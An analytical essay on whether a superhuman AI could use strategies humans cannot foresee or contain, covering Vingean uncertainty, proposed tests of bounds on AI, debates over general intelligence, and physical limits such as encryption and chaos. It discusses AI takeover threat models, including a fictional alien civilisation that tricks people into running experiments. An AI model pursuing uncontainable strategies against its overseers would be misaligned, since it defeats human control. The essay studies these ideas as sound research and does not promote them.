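A thought experiment in Yudkowsky's account of Vingean uncertainty shows how an observer can test a claim about a smarter agent without predicting any of its moves. The observer is watching Deep Blue in a position with 20 legal moves and, having no idea which it will choose, gives each a probability of 5 percent. Yudkowsky then imagines another player, RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random according to the observer's probabilities.

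Deep Blue and RandomBlue were each 5 percent likely to play whatever move the observer now sees. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the move is no evidence of which one played it. Forty such moves are no evidence either, because their ratios also multiply to 1. An observer who was better at chess and put 60 percent on the most promising move still could not tell the two apart, because RandomBlue would then draw from those probabilities instead.

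Results are much more informative. Suppose Deep Blue would win 95 percent of its games against some opponent and RandomBlue would win 5 percent, with no draws. A single win is 19 times as probable if the player is Deep Blue. If the games are independent, the ratios multiply, so ten straight wins give a ratio of 19 to the power 10, or about 6 trillion. An observer who started at a million to one against the player being Deep Blue would finish at about six million to one in favour. Ten straight losses would have given the same ratio in favour of RandomBlue, so the hypothesis could easily have failed.

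Moves carry no information while games carry so much, even though a game consists of moves, because no human observer can follow every line of play to the end. For an observer who could, the same move probabilities would have to give the same chance of winning. A human observer relies instead on a separate belief that Deep Blue chooses its moves for good reasons. Because of this belief, a strange move from Deep Blue suggests that the program has found something the observer missed, while a strange move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

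The example answers one version of Barnett's complaint, because a forecaster who knows none of the steps can still make a prediction about the outcome that could prove badly wrong. It helps much less with a claim about catastrophe, because the calculation requires ten games with agreed rules and a clear winner, and a contest that ends in human extinction can't be repeated.

It also doesn't test uncontainability, since the observer could see all 20 moves. No number of games would test Arbital's claim that people may be unable to set a low upper bound on an agent's success. Win rates of 95 percent and 5 percent are both compatible with that claim, because it concerns what people can safely rule out, not how well the agent plays.

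To test that claim, people would have to set bounds and see whether AI systems broke them. Forecasters might take 40 tasks and name, for each, a score that they are 95 percent sure the next system will not exceed. If they are good at setting bounds, the system should break about two. If it broke twelve, something would be badly wrong with the bounds, since the chance of twelve or more would be under one in a million if the tasks were independent. The tasks would not be independent, because one unexpectedly strong system could break many bounds at once, so the evidence would be weaker. Still, a long run of bounds that held would count against Arbital's claim, at least for tasks like those.

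### A test of the strong form

The definition of the strong form also suggests a test, because it describes what an observer would expect after hearing a strategy but before seeing it carried out. In a hypothetical version, an AI system proposes plans for a task with a clear result, such as making a material with a certain property. Experts first write down the approaches they would consider, then read each of the AI's plans in full and record how likely they think it is to work. Somebody then carries out the plans and compares the results with the experts' estimates.

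The experts also need to see plans that fail, mixed in without labels. Otherwise, a panel that dismissed every plan out of caution would seem to have failed to understand the ones that worked. Suppose the experts give each of 40 plans a 5 percent chance of working. If they understand the domain, about two should work. If 20 work, the experts are missing something important.

The experts might be missing a fact, as the strong form requires, or they might just not have thought far enough. To tell these cases apart, the experimenters could give the experts a computer simulation built only from the known rules of the domain. If an accurate simulation also predicts failure and the plan works anyway, the known rules were incomplete.

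| What the experts do | What happens | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| List the approach beforehand | The plan works | They had contained this strategy |
| Do not list it, but give it good odds | The plan works | The weak form |
| Give it poor odds, though a simulation from known rules predicts success | The plan works | They failed to calculate far enough |
| Give it poor odds, and the simulation also predicts failure | The plan works | The strong form |
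| Give it poor odds | The plan fails | No sign of uncontainability |

A single plan proves little, since experts sometimes misjudge ordinary plans and simulations contain mistakes. But if, over many plans, experts rated nearly every plan that worked as likely to succeed, the strong form of the claim would be false, or nearly so, for those experts, that system and that domain. There is already evidence on how well people recognise solutions found by AI, though mostly from less controlled settings.

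The test has limits that no choice of numbers can remove. It covers only the plans that an AI is willing to show, and nobody should carry out a plan for defeating a safeguard that lives depend on. A good result for the experts would also apply only to the system they tested. A defender of the claim could always say that the next system will be different, and Popper's worry applies again if the defender says so after every result.

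### The 2007 list and the Riemann hypothesis

In addition to his logical argument, Randall used MIRI's first blog post, from July 2007, to compile a list of things that an AI can do, including getting money, being charismatic, curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis. He thought the predictions had aged very well but were unfalsifiable. If the AI models of 2025 had lacked charisma entirely, that would not have contradicted the claim that an AI can be charismatic.

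The "can" is Randall's wording. MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence* makes a looser point, that people underrate intelligence because they find it hard to believe one process could have such diverse powers. In its example, a promise of a visit to Mars, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a cure for ageing all at once "just sounds wrong", yet one process had already cured smallpox, built airplanes and tamed fire. Another example, which is close to the later idea of strong uncontainability, has an onlooker millions of years ago who finds it ridiculous that creatures with such large fingers could manipulate DNA. The post adds that "A blank map does not correspond to a blank territory." This is true, but not knowing what is there is also no evidence that any particular thing is there.

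One item on the list has since come true. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, since Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes his statement that he found it "working with Claude", Anthropic's AI model. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

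Checking the proof took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics, certified both the statement and the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent programs had checked the result. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks and found no errors. His *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

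The proof settles the "can" claim, since one example is enough to refute anyone who held that AI could never contribute to a result of this depth. But the 2007 post gave no date, so nineteen years without a proof would not have refuted it. Success with one item also does not establish the others. A cure for ageing, for example, would need experiments on living bodies, which a proof does not. Nor does the proof distinguish Yudkowsky's view from that of a sceptic who expected AI to get there eventually.

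It fits the weak form of uncontainability well. Generations of mathematicians had not found a proof, and an AI helped to find one. Alpöge's part matters here because the AI did not produce the answer alone. According to coverage collected in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), the work took months of repeated, expert-guided effort.

The proof is not an example of the strong form, because mathematicians already knew the rules it relied on. They may take years to understand it, and Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages within two days and still left the main inequality unproved. But the axioms were familiar and people could inspect the steps, so they could recognise the proof as correct before they understood why it worked. A builder in the eleventh century could not have checked the plan of an air conditioner in this way, and nobody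 today can do so for a plan that depends on how people, markets or living cells will behave.

The timing of the proof is better evidence than the fact that AI could produce it, because forecasters had predicted a date. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky, who noted that a week earlier forecasters still expected a proof around 2035. They were off by about nine years, which suggests that people set their bounds on AI too low in mathematics, though one miss cannot show how often they do so. Yudkowsky also expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. If he is right, progress will come soonest where people can check the answers, and we can learn much less from the proof about strategies that nobody can check until someone has tried them.

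## The objection that intelligence is not one general power

MIRI's 2007 post treated a visit to Mars, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a cure for ageing as things one process could achieve. Some critics think the argument goes wrong here. They say "intelligence" is only a word for being good at many different things, and that no single discovery would make a machine better at all of them. If they are right, a machine that finds unforeseen proofs may not find unforeseen ways to affect a person or a power grid.

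### The betterness explosion

Hanson made the charge through a parody, *The Betterness Explosion* (2011), reprinted in the collection *Our Future*. In the parody, somebody discovers the basics of a grand theory of "betterness". He uses it to become healthier, richer and better organised, which helps him improve the theory and become better still. Soon he runs better businesses, wins elections or builds a better army, and he ends up ruling the world. Hanson's mock conclusion is that it matters enormously that the first person to find the theory is nice.

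Hanson expected readers to find this silly, because nobody has reason to think such a theory exists. But he thought people who fear an intelligence explosion were telling nearly the same story, since "intelligence" as they use it "pretty much just means 'betterness'", or at least mental betterness. When we call a person, a company or a nation intelligent, we mean that it has many useful mental abilities. Making it broadly smarter requires improving many of them, and most theories that improve abilities help with only a few.

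He allowed an exception for removing a handicap. If a drug leaves someone barely able to think, many abilities will return together when it wears off, because the drug had impaired them all. Otherwise, he thought it very hard to improve many different abilities at once. He did not call a grand theory of intelligence impossible, but he wanted "clearer indications that such a theory even exists" before taking the fear seriously.

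One reader of Hanson's parody objected that a better cup of tea and a better planet have no mechanism in common, whereas different kinds of thinking might. Hanson answered that theories of betterness could exist but were unlikely to add great power. The reader was right that the parody stretches the comparison, because "better" covers anything anyone might want. But the objection shows only that different kinds of thinking could share a mechanism, and Hanson had asked for evidence that they do.

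The blogger Scott Alexander defends the word "intelligence" in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*. Saying that Mike Tyson is stronger than somebody's grandmother means that he would beat her at lifting weights, boxing, wrestling and gripping things, and that these abilities tend to go together. It doesn't imply a mysterious essence of strength. Alexander thinks "intelligence" works the same way. The link between abilities is enough to make the word meaningful, but abilities can go together even if nobody knows how to raise them all.

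*The Futility of Intelligence* suggests deleting the word "intelligence" from a claim to see what remains. One result is "an AI will take over the world by inventing nanotechnology", which leaves the reader wondering how. The paper also suggests replacing the word with "magic". Defenders of uncontainability cannot fully supply the missing detail, since they claim that we can't foresee some of the steps. Critics can still ask them why they expect the AI to be good at nanotechnology in particular.

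Hanson was writing about sudden takeovers and did not mention uncontainability. His argument applies to uncontainability only when a defender generalizes from one domain to another. An AI that was superhuman at chemistry alone could have chemical strategies that no chemist would think of, whether or not intelligence is one general power.

### Cities and modules

A year before the parody, Hanson had compared minds with cities in *Is The City-ularity Near?* (2010). New York's land is worth trillions of dollars, mainly because of how people have organised the city, and nobody deeply understands why it works so well. He imagined brilliant people producing a mathematical theory of cities, building a perfect city, and using the profits to find a better theory and eventually conquer everyone else. He wrote that we do not worry about this because a city works well by getting lots of details right.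 Somebody building a new one from scratch would need to know in advance which changes would help. He thought the same was true of minds, whose parts depend on one another in intricate ways.

In his 2014 review of Bostrom's book, he argued more fully that human brains contain many well-honed modules, and that people have slowly built libraries of software modules as well. A system that performs well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good ones. In his view, "intelligence" is just our name for being better at many mental tasks by using many such modules, so there is "no one place to improve it". He compared someone who expects one project to invent superintelligence to someone in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming and will involve iron. That person pictures a blacksmith forging an industry.

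People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. This is the obvious reply to the objection, because it suggests a general ability, but Hanson pointed out that modules could produce the same pattern without one. Suppose each person has 100 modules whose quality varies independently, and a score on any task is the sum of the qualities of 50 modules chosen at random for that task. Two tasks will share about 25 modules, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. Nobody in this example has a general ability, and improving one module would barely change any score.

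The city comparison is weaker where a learner can make many attempts and get fast feedback. Nobody can build ten thousand New Yorks and keep the best, but a program can play millions of games of Go against itself. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero did this for three days, starting with only the rules, and became far better than any human. Yudkowsky stresses in the MIRI reply that it had a simpler design than its predecessor and lacked the hand-made features that had given the earlier program a kind of instinct for the game. Its general learning method made up for the lack of thousands of details that people had worked out over centuries. The example supports Yudkowsky on how a machine can acquire skill, but Go is one game with a clear winner, and Hanson was asking about many abilities at once.

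### A human brain in an octopus

Chollet went further than Hanson. In a 2017 essay that the MIRI reply quotes at length, he wrote that there is "no such thing as 'general' intelligence". He argued that every intelligent system we know is specialised, including Go programs, octopuses and people, whose intelligence is "specialized in the problem of being human". He suggested that a newborn human brain put into the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea might never learn to use eight limbs, and might not survive more than a few days, because a human brain has built-in expectations of hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes that move with the head.

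Yudkowsky conceded that the part of the brain that controls movement might be as rigid as Chollet supposed, but he doubted that this mattered. People did not evolve to drive cars or fly aeroplanes, yet they learn to do both, and he expected that people at a console could learn to steer an octopus-like robot, or write a learning program to do it. He also observed that humans, unlike octopuses, have walked on the Moon. The Moon differs from anywhere our ancestors lived, but an electron has the same charge there, and what people learned on Earth still holds.

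The octopus example does show that a mind can be poorly suited to a problem that another creature finds easy. But this should not reassure anyone worried about uncontainable machines. If evolution shaped human thought for a narrow range of problems, there are probably good strategies outside that range, and people are poorly equipped to notice them.

### What the no free lunch theorem says

Chollet also cited the no free lunch theorem as mathematical support. He summarised it as the result that no problem-solving algorithm can outperform random chance across all possible problems.

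Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact version for search. There is a finite set of points to try and a finite set of possible scores, and a problem is any function that assigns a score to every point. An algorithm tries points one at a time, without repeats, using only the scores found so far. After *m* tries, a performance measure turns the list of scores into a number, such as the best score so far. The theorem is that for any two algorithms, any *m*, any performance measure and any value *k*, both algorithms achieve exactly *k* on the same number of problems. If every problem is equally likely, the two algorithms therefore have the same average performance.

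For example, if each of four closed boxes either holds a prize or is empty, there are 16 possible arrangements. Whatever a searcher finds in the boxes they open, the next one holds a prize in exactly half of the arrangements that remain possible. The open boxes give no clue about the closed ones, so being clever doesn't help the searcher find prizes.

The result depends on counting every arrangement equally. A sharpened version of the theorem shows that all algorithms still tie on a set of equally likely problems exactly when the set is "closed under permutation", meaning that shuffling any problem's scores among the points gives a problem that is also in the set. The four arrangements with exactly one prize form such a set, and every method needs 2.5 tries on average to find the prize. Only 31 of the 65,535 non-empty sets that can be formed from the 16 arrangements are closed under permutation,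 or about one in 2,100. The proportion falls extremely fast as problems grow.

Igel and Toussaint show that quite ordinary kinds of structure break the condition, so the small proportion of sets that meet it are probably not the ones we meet in practice. The condition fails, for example, if neighbouring points can never differ by the full range of scores, as on a mountain where no single step leads from the lowest valley to the summit. Shuffling the heights could put that valley next to the summit, and the shuffled mountain would then fall outside the set.

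The theorem implies that a human, an octopus and a program that guesses at random perform equally well on average over all possible problems. Because it implies no differences in ability, it cannot establish a ceiling just above the human level.

### Laplace's rule and degrees of generality

Yudkowsky made the same point with coins. Suppose a coin lands heads with unknown probability θ, and every value of θ from 0 to 1 seems equally likely before the first flip. For a given θ, the probability of seeing *M* heads and *N* tails in a particular order is θ^*M* × (1 − θ)^*N*. Averaging θ over all its possible values, each weighted by the probability of the flips so far given that value, yields Laplace's rule of succession: the probability that the next flip is heads is (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2).

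After four heads and no tails, the rule assigns heads a probability of 5/6. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it assigns heads about two-thirds. Someone who started by assuming that every possible sequence of flips was equally likely could never learn anything from the flips. After a thousand heads in a row, they would still give tails a 50 percent chance, because their assumption makes a thousand heads followed by a tail as likely as 1,001 heads.

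Laplace's rule does worse than chance guessing on some sequences, but in a world with biased coins it loses far less than it gains. Probabilities must add up to 1, so a rule that gives more to some sequences has to give less to others. If 100 flips come out as 50 heads and 50 tails, the rule gives that sequence about one-eighth of the probability that it gets from someone who says 50 percent every time. If 73 of the flips are heads, the rule gives the sequence about 6,500 times as much. A person who knew from the start that the coin favoured heads by 73 to 27 would do better than the rule, but only by a factor of about nine, and would do terribly with a different coin.

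Other methods learn more than Laplace's rule does. If a coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, the rule's estimate of the chance of heads settles near 50 percent, while a person soon sees the pattern and predicts the next flip with confidence. If the coin repeats a pattern of one head and two tails, the rule's estimate settles near one-third, and a person again does much better. The extreme case is Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that considers every sequence a computer program could generate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. It would eventually learn any such pattern, though no real computer could run it.

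This gives an order of generality that the theorem does not rule out. A fixed guess of 73 percent works for one coin, Laplace's rule works for any coin with a steady bias, people can also handle many other patterns, and the ideal method can handle every computable one. The order is meaningful only because our universe has regularities. Yudkowsky saw no sharp break in this order, and so no reason to think that humans are its upper limit.

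The coins may also be a useful analogy for the octopus. A brain might be like the fixed guess, unable to learn a new body at all, or like Laplace's rule with 72 heads and 26 tails already counted, which also predicts 73 percent. If the second learner were given a coin that lands heads only 7 percent of the time, it would slowly correct its initial bias. Its estimate would fall to 13 percent after a thousand flips and below 8 percent after ten thousand.

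### The assumption that the world has structure

David Wolpert, who proved the first of the No Free Lunch theorems in the 1990s, wrote in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that they are not a reason to treat all problems as equally likely, though they are often used that way. He also considers it insufficient to reply, as people often do, that real problems are unevenly distributed, because that alone does not show which algorithm to use. How well an algorithm performs depends on how well it matches the problems it meets, so someone who prefers simple explanations is assuming that simple explanations are more often correct.

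He illustrated this with two imaginary scientists. One picks the learning method that has done best on data held back for testing, and the other picks the one that has done worst. Averaged over all possible problems, they do equally well, so even trusting what has worked before rests on an assumption about the world. Yudkowsky's coins therefore don't refute the theorem. But this doesn't support Chollet's argument, because all of science rests on the same assumption, including any study of how specialised human brains are.

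Researchers can also measure how well simple methods match real problems. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, found that real datasets compress far more than random data, so they contain patterns that a short program can describe. They also trained image-recognition networks on tables of data, such as airline delays and advertisement clicks, laid out as pictures. Although the tables had no real spatial structure, the networks learned well enough for the researchers to prove limits on their errors with new data. The language model GPT-3 strongly favoured simple number sequences, and even untrained language models tended to favour them. Goldblum and colleagues concluded that a single flexible learner with a preference for simplicity can handle many unrelated kinds of problem.

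Chollet's essay had a mixed reception among computer scientists when it appeared. Scott Aaronson, in *Quickies*, called the theorem "trivial" and thought that citing it for anything useful about the limits of AI was "not a promising sign". He found some valuable critiques in the essay but nothing close to a proof of impossibility, and he thought Chollet's certainty was as unwarranted as Kurzweil's on the other side. He added that his own views had changed, and that ten years earlier it had been far from obvious that known methods, run on faster computers with more data, would work on so many kinds of problems.

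Boaz Barak shared Chollet's dislike of the focus on "intelligence", though he did not discuss the theorem. He wrote that programs already beat most people at IQ tests and that one would surely reach the maximum score soon, but that this would not tell us much. He compared treating algorithms as minds to the old habit of treating the weather as a god. He still thought people could already build systems they understood so poorly that they could only treat them as adversaries, and he saw a real chance that some technology would eventually destroy us. Someone can therefore drop the idea of general intelligence and keep most of the worry about machines whose behaviour nobody can predict.

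### What broadly capable models change

Goldfeder, Wyder, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun and colleagues (2026) make a newer version of the argument from specialisation in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that humans only seem general because we cannot see our own blind spots. Even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player ever, is bad at chess by the standard of an ordinary computer program. They cite the no free lunch theorem too, and add that a system with limited energy will do better if it uses it on fewer tasks, so the AI that folds our proteins should not also fold our laundry.

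In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argued that a brain is general if it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, even if it does not do well in every possible environment. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time and memory, so they handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) similarly argues that humans satisfy no formal notion of generality.

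Even if all of this is true, it may not make machines any easier to contain. Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to build systems that can learn to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans cannot. Such a machine would have many options that people had not imagined, whatever it was called.

A capable system also doesn't have to be one unified mind. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) proposes that an "archipelago" of specialised experts would count as general intelligence, since much human competence is also narrow and brittle. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* considers the no free lunch theorems uninteresting here because nobody needs a machine that does well in every environment. It takes up the question of whether a generalist might in practice be hopelessly worse than a specialist, and answers that one could build a good generalist by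 networking specialists together.

Breadth does matter to how dangerous an unforeseen strategy could be. In a 2017 post that *Our Future* also reprints, Hanson argued that software that does a narrow task very well poses little extra risk, even if nobody understands how it does it, except in the case of weapons. He placed the danger in tasks of very wide scope, such as investment, management, law and government. A chess program limited to chess can baffle its opponent without doing any harm, but one that can also reason about people and computer networks has many more ways to win.

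Chollet no longer denies that general intelligence exists. By 2019, in a passage that Goldfeder and colleagues quote, he was calling human intelligence general "in a limited sense" and measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system picks up new skills across some range of tasks. In posts reproduced in *LLMs won't lead to AGI*, he says the point of general intelligence is to deal with novelty and uncertainty. He now complains that AI models lack it. In a 2025 talk reported in The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he said that the field's focus on ever-larger models had blurred the distinction between memorised skill and real general intelligence.

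Chollet (2025), in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, wrote that large-scale pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, had "plateaued on true generalization". His ARC-AGI tests measure how well a system infers rules and explores unfamiliar settings. When he launched the third version in 2026, humans could master it and most AI systems could not, according to Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*. Such a test makes sense only if there is some ability to handle the unfamiliar that is worth measuring, and in 2017 he denied something close to that. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alpöge and Claude, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026, is hard to attribute to memory, since there was no earlier proof to memorise.

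Hanson's objection has held up better than Chollet's, but the models have weakened it too. In 2017 a program that played Go could do nothing else, whereas today one model can help with a proof, write software, translate a letter and explain a tax form. Its makers trained a single network on a great deal of data and computing power, without building a separate module for each task. When they used more of both, it generally got better at many tasks together. Even Goldfeder and colleagues accept the "bitter lesson", the observation that methods which make good use of more computing power tend to beat methods built on expert knowledge of a field.

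This may not contradict Hanson's picture of what is inside a mind. A trained network could contain thousands of specialised parts, and some networks are designed to send different queries to different parts. But training can adjust all those parts, so one process can improve them together even if there is no central part to improve. Too little data and computing power may have been holding back many abilities at once, much as the drug did in Hanson's exception.

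However, he wanted evidence of a theory that would let one machine improve itself across the board in days or weeks, and nobody has found such a theory. Computing power is different because it costs money, takes time to build, and is for sale to rivals, which matters to his separate case against one project overtaking the rest of the world. The gains from it are also uneven. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that training a model on one task can make it worse at another when the two compete for the same capacity. A defender who has seen an AI do something unforeseen in mathematics therefore has some reason, and more than in 2011, to expect surprises elsewhere, but would still need to look at how the same AI does with people, markets or living cells.

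## Physical and informational limits on what any mind can do

People, markets and living cells all obey physical law, and so would any machine that tried to influence them. It would have to work with the evidence it could get and a finite amount of computing, however general its abilities. Yudkowsky accepts this but doubts that the limits lie anywhere near human ability. The importance of each limit therefore depends on how close it comes to problems that people care about.

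### Lead, gold and the empty sky

In Yudkowsky's example, no mind could turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents, because the number of protons in an atom determines which element it is, and lead has 82 while gold has 79. Chemical reactions rearrange the outer electrons and involve a few electronvolts per atom, whereas knocking protons out of a nucleus takes millions.

The argument covers only chemical methods. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, reported in 2025 that near misses between beams of lead nuclei had turned some of the lead into gold, about 29 trillionths of a gram over four years. An agent that wanted gold could also buy it. A known law can rule out one method of achieving a goal almost completely and still leave another method available.

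The argument from the Fermi paradox covers more possibilities but gives weaker evidence. Suppose the chance of seeing no sign of aliens is 80 percent if nothing can outrun light and 40 percent if something can. Seeing no sign then favors the light-speed limit by a likelihood ratio of only 2. If life is so rare that humans are alone, the sky would look empty either way, and its emptiness would be no evidence about what advanced agents can do. The argument also applies only to feats that people could detect from a great distance, which excludes talking past a guard or designing a new virus.

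### What a falling apple can show

Missing information is a different kind of limit. If two hypotheses predict exactly the same observations, their likelihood ratio is 1, and no amount of thought about those observations will tell the hypotheses apart.

Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message* is about how little evidence a very good reasoner might need. In it, people somewhat cleverer than us see stars brighten or dim, one each second, always by a factor of exactly 256. In about a month and a half they receive 4,194,304 bits, which seem to form a picture. They study it for ten years before the second picture arrives. The second picture fits well with one of their two main theories, that the first shows objects in five-dimensional space. They have to make a major correction after the third picture, but the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected.

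Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his evidence efficiently. He adds that a superintelligence with a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. He agrees that there is a limit, since one more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. Twenty bits could therefore at best pick out one possibility from about a million. A photograph contains millions of bits, which by this measure is more than enough to identify a short set of equations. But Yudkowsky also notes that a bit carries no information about anything it isn't correlated with, and the dispute depends on whether the bits in such images meet this condition.

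A computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied in 2023 that the frames contain the wrong information. A few of them might reveal solid objects, three dimensions and a steady downward acceleration. Further frames add very little. None shows that masses attract one another, the central idea of Newton's theory.

Two apples of 100 grams, half a metre apart, pull on each other with a force of less than three trillionths of a newton. In ten seconds, with nothing else acting on them, each would move about a billionth of a metre. titotal's figure for this distance is about a tenth of that, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact number. A gentle breeze pushes an apple billions of times as hard. To measure such a pull, Henry Cavendish needed heavy balls, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out the wind.

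The frames also fit several rival theories. The ground might push or pull on everything equally, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. To prefer Newton's theory, the machine would have to assume that something outside the picture was about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple. Telling Newton's theory from Einstein's is harder still, because the extra drift in Mercury's orbit is only about a hundredth of a degree per century. titotal then revealed that the apple and grass in the article's pictures were computer graphics, made by software that included neither theory.

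titotal took Yudkowsky to mean that the machine would give general relativity a decent probability, and the reply is convincing against that claim. Yudkowsky's wording is weaker, and the spaceship even helps him. Apples would fall in it just as they do on Earth, and Einstein reached general relativity partly by asking what follows if nobody in a closed lift can tell the two situations apart. A good reasoner might well put something like his theory on its list after a few frames. It would have no way to know that the theory was true, and a plan that relied on it would be a gamble.

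*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) also starts from how little data Einstein had. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, concludes that Einstein's theory required an imaginative leap that generalising from observations could not have supplied, and that present language models can't make such leaps. If he is right about Einstein, scarce data restrict what a mind can confirm much more than what it can propose.

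Researchers have begun to test whether AI can do the same. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, described several attempts for the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily. Hassabis had proposed training a language model on nothing written after 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. An independent researcher trained a model on text from before 1900 and told it about experiments that had puzzled physicists of the time. The model once suggested that light breaks up into separate pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon, but it mostly failed. It was also trained on far less text than an ordinary modern model, so its failure may be weak evidence about stronger ones.

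The same report also describes an experiment in which Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues gave a model data on many simulated planetary systems, all of which obeyed Newton's law. The model produced a different wrong law for each system. The data contained the evidence it needed, so missing information can't explain the failure. An information limit applies to the best possible reasoner, and a real system can fall far short of that limit.

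Yudkowsky has also been strict about evidence for his own side. In the LessWrong discussion *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, someone cited a program that had found conservation laws as support for Yudkowsky's view of superintelligence. A critic pointed out that the program's makers had told it to look for conserved quantities, in a setting where they knew this would work. In a reply, someone who appears to be Yudkowsky agreed and called the work "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo".

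An agent with instruments can also collect better data. The British research agency ARIA built Albert, a system of AI agents that proposes hypotheses and runs experiments in simulated laboratories. In *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026), ARIA tested Albert on discovering the hidden laws of five invented worlds, including one for physics and one for genetics, whose rules were unlike Earth's. Results improved sharply over six months as the underlying models improved, but they varied a lot between worlds and between models.

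titotal accepts that no real AI would know as little as the one with the webcam. Today's language models have read about general relativity, so they don't need to derive it from fruit. They do lack facts that nobody has recorded, such as what an untested drug does in the human body. To learn those, a machine would have to run the experiment, find somebody to run it, or spot existing data that bear on the question. Even the people in Yudkowsky's story do this. Before they can act in their senders' world, they read its physics papers and trick somebody there into mixing chemicals for them.

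### What hard problems do and do not rule out

Having the right evidence isn't enough if working out what it implies would take longer than the age of the universe. Yudkowsky measures the people in *That Alien Message* against Solomonoff induction, which he called "utterly intractable" in his reply to Chollet for MIRI. There are about 10^301 programs 1,000 bits long, and no physical machine could try them all. Any real mind can search only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, so it depends on good shortcuts.

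Computer scientists have strong reasons to think that some problems have no shortcut that always works. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, a driver wants the shortest round trip through a set of towns. With 20 towns there are about 60 million billion possible trips, and each added town multiplies the number. The problem is "NP-hard", meaning that a fast method for every case would also yield fast methods for thousands of other problems. "Fast" here means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of towns. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

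If they are right, even a superintelligence could not quickly find the shortest trip on every possible map. But this limit concerns the worst case, and a particular map may be easy. In 2006 mathematicians found the shortest trip through 85,900 points and proved that none was shorter. A driver may also accept a slightly longer trip. On ordinary maps, a method from the 1970s always finds a trip at most one and a half times as long as the shortest, and usually does much better. Computational hardness therefore limits an agent only if its plan requires exact answers to hard cases.

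Encryption comes closer to setting a practical limit, because its designers aim for problems that are hard in the typical case. A random 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values. Suppose an attacker can only guess, and each guess uses only the minimum energy an ordinary computer needs to erase one bit at three degrees above absolute zero. Trying every key would take about as much energy as 30 billion supernovae release, not counting neutrinos. A quantum computer would need far fewer steps, but still more than 10^38.

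These calculations assume that the attacker has to guess the key. Nobody has proved that guessing is the best way to break a practical cipher, so a stronger mathematician might find a better one. An attacker could also steal the key, for example by finding it on a note under the keyboard. As with lead and gold, the calculations rule out only one way of getting the secret.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

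More computing power doesn't help an agent predict something so sensitive that the agent can't measure it accurately enough. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) quotes the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who argues that uncertainty builds up until predictions become useless, and that this places a fundamental limit on intelligent decisions.

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, tried to show such a limit exactly. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, simplified the game to a ball moving at constant speed on a flat, frictionless board among three round disks. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 centimetres, and the gap *L* between disks is at least 5 centimetres.

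Two possible paths for the ball might start out parallel, a tiny distance *d* apart. They meet a disk's curved edge at slightly different points. Even if the ball hits almost head-on, the angle of the edge differs by *d*/*R* between those points. The bounce doubles this difference, so the paths leave at an angle of 2*d*/*R* to each other. After they cross the gap they are 2*Ld*/*R* apart, which is 5*d*. An off-centre hit separates them more, so every bounce multiplies the error by at least five.

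After *N* bounces the error is at least 5^*N* times its starting size. An error the width of an atom, 10^−10 metres, grows to 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one path could hit the middle of a disk while the other missed it.

Better instruments extend the prediction surprisingly little. Someone who knows the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. Measuring it a million times as precisely, to the width of an atom, raises this to about 12, because the error grows about fivefold with each bounce and so takes only eight or nine bounces to grow a millionfold.

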